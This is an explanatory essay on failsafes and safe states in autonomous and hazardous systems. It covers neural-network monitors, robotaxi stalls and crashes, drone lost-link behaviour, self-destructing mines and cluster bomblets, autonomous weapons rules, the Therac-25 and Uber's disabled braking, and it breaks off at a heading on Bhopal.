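One possible solution is a monitor, a second program that checks whether the network's output can be trusted. Many monitors look for inputs that differ from the network's training examples, which might include an image of a snow-covered road if the network was trained only on clear ones. But the network can get unfamiliar images right and ordinary ones wrong, so a monitor that detects every unusual image could still miss many dangerous mistakes.

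The number of images makes the usual trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms harder for such a monitor. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second, 1 image in 10,000 leads to a dangerous mistake, and the monitor misses 5% of those mistakes while wrongly rejecting 1% of good images. In an hour of driving, the results would be:

| Result in one hour | Number of images |
|---|---|
| Images examined | 36,000 |
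| Dangerous mistakes | 3.6 |
| Mistakes caught | 3.4 |
| Mistakes missed | 0.2 |
| False alarms | about 360 |

At these error rates, the vehicle would stop for no reason about six times a minute, and only about 1 alarm in 100 would be real. Cutting false stops to one every 100 hours would require the monitor to wrongly reject no more than 1 image in 3.6 million. Raising its threshold that far would normally make it miss many more real mistakes.

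The designer could require five alarms in a row before the vehicle brakes. This removes brief errors, but consecutive images look much alike, so a monitor that is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about the next. Waiting for four more images also takes 0.4 seconds. At 15 m/s, the vehicle travels another 6 m in that time, which increases its stopping distance on a dry road from 23 m to 29 m.

Test results for these monitors are therefore hard to use without also knowing how often the network makes dangerous mistakes, how long the monitor takes to respond, and whether the test images came from the place where the machine will work. A monitor tested on obvious oddities, such as pictures of animals shown to a network that reads road signs, may do much worse when the lens is dirty or the sun is low.

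A fixed task can make the problem easier. A slow warehouse robot can carry a laser scanner that stops it for any object within its braking distance, whether or not a neural network has recognised the object. The robot will also stop for empty boxes, but its owner can accept these extra stops because there is no fast traffic behind the robot.

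## When stopping is itself dangerous

Stopping is a good safe state for a slow warehouse robot, but other machines are dangerous if they stop suddenly or in the wrong place. Their failsafes can detect a fault, act in time and reach the state their designers specified, and still hurt someone because that state was wrong for the situation.

### Shutting down in the right order

A chemical plant can't simply switch off. Perez explains that the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and that an abrupt halt may cause a runaway reaction, a burst vessel or a toxic gas release.

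When two liquids in a tank react and give off heat, cutting the power to the whole plant stops the feed pump, but also the stirrer and the cooling pump. The liquids already in the tank keep reacting, and the reaction speeds up as the heat builds. A safe shutdown stops the feed first, keeps stirring and cooling until the reaction has died down, and only then lowers the pressure and switches off the pumps. Springs can close the feed valve and open the cooling valve without power. But the cooling pump needs a backup supply, so this safe state depends on energy, unlike a signal arm that falls under its own weight.

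American workplace law accounts for the danger of stopping. A federal court can halt an operation that puts workers in imminent danger, but Perez notes that the court must let the owner shut down "in a safe and orderly manner".

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 similarly distinguishes between categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. Suppose a heavy grinding wheel coasts for a minute after losing power, but its motor can brake it in five seconds. The controlled stop ends the danger 55 seconds sooner, provided the motor and its controller still work. If the controller is faulty, cutting the power is safer.

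Escalators have two kinds of stop because a sudden stop can injure riders. A "glide stop" slows the steps gradually for ordinary halts. The emergency button stops them at once, so pressing it makes sense only if someone is already in worse danger.

### The minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls a driverless car's safe state the minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A level 3 system can rely on a driver to take over, while a level 4 system has to reach this condition by itself.

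Despite the reassuring name, the standard sets no minimum level of safety for the stop. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for four years to add one. He says a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help where a human driver would not. He also regrets that the term may soon change to "mitigated risk condition". That term would be even weaker, because a mitigated risk need only be lower than before.

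UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, does not prescribe one safe state for every vehicle, so the maker has to justify its choice in an assurance case. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically with a driver on board. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre". In the original regulation, this meant slowing to a stop in its own lane. That is better than driving on with nobody in control, but it leaves a stationary car in traffic.

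China issued a mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 vehicles in August 2026. It is planned to take effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布* (唐 and 周, 2026). Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that it sets requirements for triggering and carrying out minimum-risk strategies. It also requires a system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person. If regulators apply that comparison to where and how a car stops, it would provide something like the floor Smith wants.

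### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco when one of them dragged a pedestrian along the road. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). It began at 9:29 in the evening on 2 October 2023:

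1. A Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road, and she ended up in the path of the Cruise car in the next lane.
2. The Cruise car, which had no passengers, also hit her. Its front wheel ran over her and it stopped with her underneath.
3. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of the traffic lane after a side impact.
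4. About 0.05 seconds after stopping, the car moved off again. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged her 20 feet.
5. Her body obstructed the car, so its wheels slipped. The slip triggered a separate failure response, which brought the car gradually to a halt.

The software never detected that a person was trapped, although a side camera showed part of her legs throughout. Without the wheel slip, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

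Pulling over is often sensible after a side impact, since a car left in the lane may cause a second collision. In this case, pulling over was far worse than staying put. Koopman would have expected the car to stay still and contact Cruise's remote assistance centre. A fully autonomous car would have nobody to ask, so before moving, its software would have to determine with high confidence that the road under and around the car was clear.

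As a rough calculation, suppose that waiting in the lane leads to a second serious crash 1 time in 1,000, and that this crash would be about as harmful as dragging someone. Moving is then safer only if the chance that someone is trapped under the car is below 1 in 1,000. If the software estimates that chance at 1 in 100, the car should stay where it is.

The crash ended Cruise's expansion. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already asked the company to scale back after a collision with a fire engine injured a passenger. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were not safe for public use and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide and recalled the fleet to change the collision software. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

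### San Francisco's power cut

A car that stops in a bad place can injure someone or block a street. Hundreds of cars stopping for the same reason can obstruct a whole district.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they would sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they could go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and the resulting delays added to the congestion.

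Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities commission that some lights had failed by noon, but requests did not rise far above normal until about 5 pm. At about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them to depots. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they seemed to need outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff had to retrieve it after the rest. The total includes some ordinary traffic stops, so it overstates the number caused by dark signals.

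City records add what happened around the cars. In SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's transport agency, writing also for its police, fire and emergency departments, counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars. The previous Saturday there had been six. The 42 included these cases:

- A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.
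- Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. A dispatcher was still on hold to the company 21 minutes after the city had first told driverless car operators to avoid the area.
- Waymos blocked public transport vehicles in seven incidents, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes.

Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. Waymo knew of two cars that responders had moved themselves, but the city had documented at least four. The city acknowledges that the power cut caused much of the disruption and that its records were not designed to separate the effects of the power cut from those of Waymo's cars.

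### How a short delay becomes a blockage

Waymo has not said how many assistants were on duty, but an example shows how a backlog can grow. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and its staff can answer 10 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car requests help once every 200 minutes of driving, so the staff receive 4 requests a minute and answer them promptly.

During a power cut, each car needs help after every 20 minutes of driving. The fleet would now send 40 requests a minute if every car were moving, four times as many as the staff can handle. Cars therefore join the queue until only 200 are still driving, because 200 cars produce 10 requests a minute. The other 600 are standing still, and each waits an hour for an answer:

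| | Normal day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time between requests | 200 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Requests answered per minute | 4 | 10 |
| Cars driving | about 800 | 200 |
| Cars waiting | very few | 600 |
| Wait for an answer | short | 60 minutes |

In this example, no car has a fault and every assistant works at full speed. The queue forms because the cars all depend on the same assistants, much as redundant valves can fail together from a common cause. Adding cars without adding assistants makes the queue longer.

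Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages did not look like a software failure in the cars but were an "operational management failure". He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Suspending service does not clear a fleet from the road immediately, however, and the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. Smith saw in images of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free particular cars first. Like a chemical plant, a fleet may need to be shut down in a planned order.

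Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so cars there ask for fewer confirmations. These changes address the problem that occurred, but an earthquake might also bring down the wireless networks. Smith points out that the cars could then receive no remote help. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand some proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly.

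San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises to test them. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for its rulemaking. The city has the better argument, because the harm from a shared failure depends on fleet size and Waymo's fixes address only one cause.

A stopped electric car also needs enough charge to drive away later. On 4 July 2026, Waymos sat in heavy traffic after San Francisco's holiday fireworks. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that dozens were caught in the jam and some needed towing. Nobody reported an injury. Not all of the cars had entered a failsafe state,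 but the flat batteries show that a machine that uses power while it waits can't wait indefinitely.

### Wuhan's stalled robotaxis

In a larger simultaneous stop, at least 100 cars from the technology company Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, halted on the roads of Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police blamed a "system failure" and said there were no injuries, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported waits of nearly two hours.

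The stationary cars also endangered the traffic behind them. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports several rear-end collisions by drivers who could not avoid the cars in time. According to one passenger's account, repeated in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within about five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. The passenger pressed the emergency button, and an agent blamed a network fault and agreed that the passenger could leave.

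Reports differ on why the cars stopped. 凤凰网 states, without naming a source, that they lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimum-risk strategy. Kiến Thức's *200 robotaxi tê liệt giữa đường*, which puts the number of stopped cars at about 200, cites an unnamed source for the claim that Baidu engineers ordered the stop to collect data. Under the first explanation, each car's failsafe responded as designed to a shared loss of communication, whereas under the second, the stop itself created the danger.

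No official source has confirmed either account. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause, and FintecDaily still found no public explanation in September. Without an explanation, other operators can't tell whether their cars have the same weakness.

Regulators nevertheless reacted quickly. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* describes a national freeze on new licences and a suspension of Baidu's service in Wuhan. Licensing resumed gradually after an industry-wide review, and in August users in Wuhan could again call cars in some outer districts.

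凤凰网 also describes the version of China's new standard that its drafters submitted for approval in June. That version would require the onboard system to control the car safely by itself if communication became unstable or remote assistance failed. Such a rule would help if the Wuhan cars lost their cloud link, but it would not obviously help if the company itself sent all of them a command to stop.

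Waymo acted earlier when floods reached San Francisco on 18 November 2026. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that the company paused its service at about 11 a.m. and describes two cars blocking flooded roads. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) mentions several blocked intersections. Unlike in Wuhan, this was not a stop of the whole fleet. An early pause limits how many cars get stuck but doesn't help a car that has already halted in the water.

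### Drones that lose their radio link

A drone needs a different set of safe states because it can't park in the air. Before the flight, its maker or operator chooses what it will do if it loses the radio link to its pilot. Each of the usual choices suits some surroundings and is dangerous in others:

| Lost-link behaviour | When it works well | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hover and wait | The link is likely to return soon | The battery is low or the wind is strong |
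| Return to the launch point | The route is clear and the launch point has not moved | A crane stands in the way, or the drone took off from a moving boat |
| Land immediately | The ground below is empty and level | People, traffic or water lie below |
| Terminate the flight, for example by cutting the motors | The drone is leaving a safe area and the ground below is empty | Anyone is underneath |

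A drone may fail to carry out even a well-chosen failsafe. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight in Maryland. It should have turned back automatically, but a software fault stopped it from doing so. It flew on into the restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control and landed it safely.

Such a fault stays hidden on flights where the drone keeps its link. An operator can test for it by deliberately cutting the link over empty ground, but this would not show how the drone behaves when its battery is low or a new building stands on its route home.

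Several drones can also lose contact with the same ground station at once. If they all return to one launch point at the same height, they may collide even though each drone's plan is sensible on its own. The operator can avoid this by assigning each one a different return height and landing place in advance.

### Choosing a safe state for a whole fleet

A safety target that counts only how often each machine stops can miss the danger of many machines stopping at once. Suppose that 1,000 cars each stop in traffic for ten minutes once a month. If they stop at random times, about 0.2 cars are stationary at any moment on average. If they all stop together, the city has 1,000 stationary cars for ten minutes. Each car stops equally often and for the same length of time in both cases, but an ambulance can get past one stopped car much more easily than 1,000.

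The fleet's designer therefore needs to know how many cars a single event could stop and where they would be. The designer could make each car able to reach a parking place without remote help, or have the fleet stop sending cars into an area as soon as several have trouble there. Emergency crews also need a quick way to move a car that remains in the road. In San Francisco, firefighters first try hand signals, then try to reach the company through the car's outside speaker. If the company's staff can't move the car remotely, they may release control to the crew. This process takes longest when many cars need help at once.

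More choices also mean more ways to choose wrongly, as the Cruise crash showed.

Deciding where to stop is easier when a vehicle's task is fixed. The operator of a shuttle on one short route can inspect every stretch in advance and mark where the shuttle may stop, such as a lay-by, and where it should keep moving if it can, such as a level crossing or the entrance to a fire station. The operator can also check that the whole fleet has room to stop at once. A robotaxi that serves a whole city has to make most of these judgements while driving, possibly while impaired by the same fault that requires it to stop.

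## Mines and other weapons built to disable themselves

A landmine has one function in one place, and nobody decides when it goes off. Soldiers who scatter mines from an aircraft can't go back to test or repair them, so a mine that is supposed to become harmless after the fighting has to disable itself. Most failsafes may never have to act, but a mine's failsafe must eventually act in every mine that nobody has set off or cleared. The number of dangerous mines left over is therefore the number still in place multiplied by the failsafe's probability of failure on demand (PFD).

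### A timer backed by a dying battery

Designers combine self-destruction with self-deactivation. In self-destruction, a timer detonates the mine at a preset time. TWZ's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?* lists settings of 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days for the BLU-91, an American anti-tank mine. In self-deactivation, the mine uses up a part it needs to work, usually its battery, so a footstep or a passing vehicle no longer sets it off.

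A mine can destroy itself only if its timer runs, its battery has enough power and its detonator works. If the timer stops, the battery can still disable the mine by going flat. But deactivation leaves the explosive in the ground. A farmer can't tell a deactivated mine from a live one, and clearance teams have to treat both as live. Self-destruction is therefore the primary mechanism, and the flat battery is the backup. Because the battery has to outlast the timer to power self-destruction, a mine whose timer fails stays live until the battery runs down.

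The main international standard belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols restrict particular weapons. *Amended Protocol II*, which covers mines, requires them to comply strictly with a technical annex. For anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery deliver, the annex allows no more than 10% to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With the backup included, no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. If an army lays 10,000 such mines, and nobody sets off or clears any of them, the standard permits the following:

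| Time after laying | Condition of the mines | Most the standard allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Not yet destroyed, possibly live | 1,000 |
| 120 days | Still working as mines | 10 |

If 1,000 mines miss their deadline, the backup has to disable at least 990 of them, or 99%. The disabled mines may still contain explosive. The annex also sets no limit on how many mines can stay live between the two deadlines, so a family that returns home on day 31 could face up to 1,000 live mines in the area.

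Mines that soldiers lay by hand need neither mechanism if the army fences, marks and guards the minefield. The protocol therefore lets human supervision replace the failsafe, but only as long as guards are present.

### The American claim of 6 in a million

American officials claim far better results than the protocol requires. In *Landmine Policy*, a 2020 Pentagon statement, Mercado put the chance of an American mine remaining active after its preset period at 6 in 1 million. At that rate, about one in every 167,000 mines would remain active, whereas the protocol would permit 167 of them to.

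By the 3/n rule, showing this directly with 95% confidence would require testing 500,000 mines and finding none still active. The statement did not include the number the military had tested. Engineers could also get such a figure by multiplying the failure rates of the two mechanisms. If the timer and the battery mechanism each fail once in 400 times, independently, both fail about 6 times in a million. But if one failure in ten disables both mechanisms, the result rises to about 250 in a million. That would still leave only two or three active mines out of 10,000, well within the protocol's limit, so the American mines could meet the standard even if the published figure is about 40 times too low.

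There is little evidence from real use. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, photographs appeared that showed mines on the ground near the Iranian city of Shiraz. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that four munitions experts had identified them as BLU-91/Bs, from the American air-dropped Gator system. US Central Command would not tell CBS News whether it had used them. The photographs alone don't show that a timer failed, because they may date from before the mines were due to self-destruct.

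Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked what precautions the military took against munition failure and whether it had warned civilians. A warning matters even if every timer works, because the mines self-destruct by exploding and people nearby cannot know when that will happen.

### The M85 in tests and in Lebanon

Cluster munitions provide better evidence. These are shells, rockets or bombs that release many bomblets, which should explode when they land. Those that don't, called duds, can kill people for years afterwards. Israel Military Industries (IMI) designed the M85 bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism to reduce the number of duds, and many governments regarded the M85 as the best of its kind.

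King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, compared its test results with what clearance teams found in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah. Their publisher, Norwegian People's Aid, clears mines and took part in the campaign against cluster munitions, but one of the three worked for Norway's military research institute. They describe how the bomblet works:

1. A spinning artillery shell opens several hundred metres above the ground and throws out 49 bomblets.
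2. A ribbon on each bomblet unfurls, and its drag unscrews a striker.
3. The spin moves a detonator into line beneath the striker. The bomblet is now armed, and a slow-burning delay starts.
4. On landing, the striker hits the detonator.
5. If the bomblet hasn't exploded, the delay should set off the same detonator about 15 seconds after it started burning.

The failsafe in step 5 depends on steps 2 and 3. A bomblet that never arms can't explode on landing or destroy itself. A bad detonator also defeats both mechanisms. King and colleagues count at least 20 possible causes of failure before either mechanism is ready to work, and each is a common cause of failure for both.

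Norway fired 9,408 bomblets in 2006 and published a dud rate of about 1%. In Lebanon, three sites had clear enough evidence to calculate a dud rate.

| | Norwegian tests | Three sites in Lebanon |
|---|---|---|
| Bomblets | 9,408 | at most 392 |
| Duds | 104 | 42 |
| Dud rate | 1.1% | at least 10.7% |

The Lebanese figures leave out shells that opened too low or not at all. At one site, including them would raise the dud rate from 12% to 25%. The figures are also biased in the other direction, because clearance teams had records only of places where they had found duds. That probably raises the average, but it can hardly account for the whole difference. If bomblets failed independently 1% of the time, the chance of three shells leaving 17 duds, as they did at one site, would be less than one in a billion.

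### Why the tests said so little about the failsafe

The Norwegian range had a flat surface of hard gravel, which suits bomblets designed to explode on impact. Nearly all the armed bomblets exploded on landing, so the self-destruct mechanism was needed only 35 times in 9,408 firings. It failed 9 of those times, a PFD of about 26%. Because the sample is so small, the true PFD could plausibly be anywhere between 14% and 42%.

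Without self-destruction, the test would have produced 130 duds instead of 104, a rate of 1.4% instead of 1.1%. The M85's low dud rate therefore came mostly from its ordinary fuze. On mud or snow, many more bomblets would fail to explode on landing, and the self-destruct mechanism would matter much more. If 1 armed bomblet in 10 failed on impact, a failsafe with a 26% probability of failure on demand would leave about 26 armed duds for every 1,000 armed bomblets.

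Soft ground can't explain the dud rate in Lebanon, though, because King and colleagues describe the ground there as mostly hard. They also describe the weather as good and the gun crews as under little stress. They suspect that the shells spun too fast. A stronger propellant charge makes a shell spin faster, which can crush part of a bomblet's fuze as the bomblet leaves the shell. In the tests, the dud rate rose to 1.5% with the strongest charge that Norway's guns could take. Israel has guns that can fire a stronger one, but King and colleagues did not know which charges its army had used. About half of the duds they analysed in Lebanon had armed properly, compared with 9 of the 104 in Norway. Damage that prevents arming does not account for those duds, and much of the difference between the dud rates in Lebanon and in the tests remains unexplained.

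### What the maker and the armies said

IMI defended the M85 by counting only armed duds. King and colleagues cite a February 2007 letter in which the company told an Australian Senate inquiry that this "hazardous dud rate" was 0.06%. IMI compared it with rates of 20% to 40% for American bomblets, which included unarmed duds. In Lebanon, the M85's armed duds alone came to about 5%.

IMI also said that a safety mechanism kept people from arming a dud by accident. Norwegian researchers tested this by putting unarmed duds in cement mixers for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling and transport. The designers had intended bomblets that failed to arm to be safe, and the researchers expected none to explode, but 18 of the 93 M85s did.

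British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a dud rate of 0.74%, which implies about 760 duds among the 102,802 bomblets they fired. A Norwegian ordnance expert who served there remembered two to four duds per shell, which would mean 4,000 to 8,000 in total, though nobody did a systematic count. After a Norwegian trial in 2005 gave a rate of 2.3%, Britain's Ministry of Defence combined that result with its own acceptance tests and got 1.9%. The Israeli army did not release the locations or numbers of the bomblets it fired in Lebanon, data that would have allowed a better estimate.

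Users of the M85 could reasonably say that it left far fewer duds than the older American bomblets, although King and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from self-destruction and how much from better manufacture. But a low claimed dud rate can encourage armies to fire more of a weapon, or to fire it with less care. By one estimate, four million bomblets of all types fell on southern Lebanon, so even a true dud rate of 1% would have left 40,000 unexploded on the ground.

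Norwegian People's Aid's *M85* (2007) informed the negotiations for the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons like the M85 despite their self-destruct mechanisms. The study was republished in September 2025 with its text unchanged and a new notice mentioning Lithuania's withdrawal from the convention.

### Mine law in retreat

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves, regardless of how often the self-destruct mechanism fails. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that the treaty now binds 162 countries. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently, but Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew in 2025 and 2026. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the treaty during its war with Russia. Human Rights Watch considers this unlawful because the treaty does not allow suspension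 during a war.

Poland is moving to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). If Poland laid them all and they only just met the protocol's standard for scattered mines, 1.5 million could fail to self-destruct within 30 days and 15,000 could still work after 120 days. Mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, but that total does not separate mines with a self-destruct mechanism from those without one.

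The United States never joined the treaty. The Biden administration had barred the use of anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, as Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon* recounts. On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced that policy with interim rules. His memo, published by the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, sets no express geographic limits. Every activated mine must self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up self-deactivation feature. The memo also requires checks on stored mines, since hidden faults accumulate with age. It called for a recommendation on a permanent policy within 90 days, and the interim rules apply until the secretary signs one.

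The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) already contained the 30-day rule. The rules on where commanders may use mines have changed since the Biden years, and the safety of that change depends heavily on the self-destruct and deactivation mechanisms. The memo also encourages the military to consider another kind of failsafe, a system that soldiers can switch on remotely when a threat appears and off when it has passed. Such a system needs a radio link and someone to send the command.

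### Weapons that choose their own targets

A mine responds to whatever presses on it or passes close by, while more advanced weapons search for a target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person activates such a weapon, which then attacks using sensor data and preset target characteristics. The operator may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where.

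The January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires such a weapon to complete its attack within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. If jamming or distance has cut the radio link, it can't get that input and must end the attack. The designer then has to choose a safe state, and the choice depends on the weapon, because a gun on a ground vehicle can stop firing but a missile already in flight will still land somewhere.

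A clock can enforce the time limit, and a navigation receiver can enforce the boundary as long as nobody jams it. Neither can detect that the weapon has misclassified an ambulance as an army lorry, so that error would not trigger the failsafe.

Suppose an army launches 1,000 such weapons. Twenty stray outside their permitted time or area, and the failsafe stops 99% of these. Another ten attack the wrong target within the permitted time and area, so the failsafe doesn't stop them. The army should expect about ten wrongful attacks, and a perfect clock and boundary check would barely reduce that number. Under the directive, testing must be realistic and developers must minimise failures, but there is no maximum failure rate comparable to the mine protocol's 1 in 1,000.

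The laws of war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, already apply to lethal autonomous weapons, but international rules specific to these weapons are still at an early stage. In September 2026, a group of experts from 128 countries agreed on a text that defines them, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. The text went to the review conference of the conventional weapons treaty, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Beforehand, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

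The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, which 163 states had supported in a UN committee the month before. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a few governments can block what most members want. One advocacy organisation counts the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the main opponents of negotiations.

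The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly. A ban on unpredictable weapons would need a test of predictability, which is harder to write than the test for mines. An inspector can lay 10,000 mines on a range and count how many still work after 120 days. Counting an autonomous weapon's wrongful attacks would require a realistic mix of soldiers, civilians and deception, and a record of what the weapon had identified before each strike.

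## Failsafes that people neglect, switch off or do not use

A fully autonomous system has no operator, but people still decide which failsafes it has, whether to leave them switched on and how much to spend on maintaining them. Those decisions can disable a failsafe even if none of its parts has broken. Nobody adjusts a mine's timer after soldiers have laid the mine, but owners, engineers and maintenance crews can reach most other failsafes for as long as the machine works.

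### The interlocks missing from the Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. The X-ray mode used an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the electron mode did, and a turntable had to place a filter in the beam's path. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a massive overdose.

The older Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against such errors. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. In its safety analysis, the company ignored programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without explaining how it reached that figure.

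Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Engineers later found related software faults in the Therac-20, where hardware interlocks had prevented any injuries. This is unusually direct evidence that the interlocks protected patients from software faults.

AECL left the interlocks out when it designed the new model, but it could have added them after the second accident, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario. The machine stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed a key to proceed, which was standard practice, and the same thing happened again. After the fifth pause, the key no longer resumed treatment. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. A typical single dose is about 200.

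A consultant hired by the clinic recommended a separate device to check the turntable, and Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to install one. The regulator also wanted dose-rate faults to end the treatment instead of pausing it. AECL reduced the permitted retries from five to three and did not install the device at that time. It had not established the cause of the accident but claimed that its other changes had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, and four more overdoses followed.

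Leveson and Turner explain that the 1987 repairs included a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation, whatever the software is doing. The lesson did not spread far, and 30 years later Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

### Uber's disabled emergency brakes

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Volvo came from the factory with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* gives possible interference between Volvo's radars and Uber's sensors as the reason.

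Uber's own system could brake hard, but with restrictions. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the American transport accident investigator, reconstructs the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | What Uber's system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The system switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier movements at each change |
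| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay in which it would not brake |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually |

The car hit her at about 39 mph. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, either the system was supposed to check the hazard or the person in the driver's seat was to take over, but the system did not warn that person when the delay began. If a collision seemed unavoidable after the delay, the system would not brake hard to lessen the impact.

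When the system recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 m from the point of impact. By a rough calculation, if it had started to brake 0.3 seconds after that instead of delaying further, it would have hit her at about 27 mph. This assumes braking at 7 m/s², the most that Uber's system allowed.

The NTSB concluded that disabling Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of redundancy and increased the risk. The Daily Beast's *Uber Turned Off Braking System in Fatal 2018 Autonomous Driving Test* reported that investigators thought the factory system would probably have prevented the death. The official probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. Uber had made her the main protection in an emergency, and a fully autonomous car with the same settings would have had no operator to intervene.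 After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available during automated driving and allowed its own system to brake hard to reduce the force of a collision.

### Bhopal's protective systems

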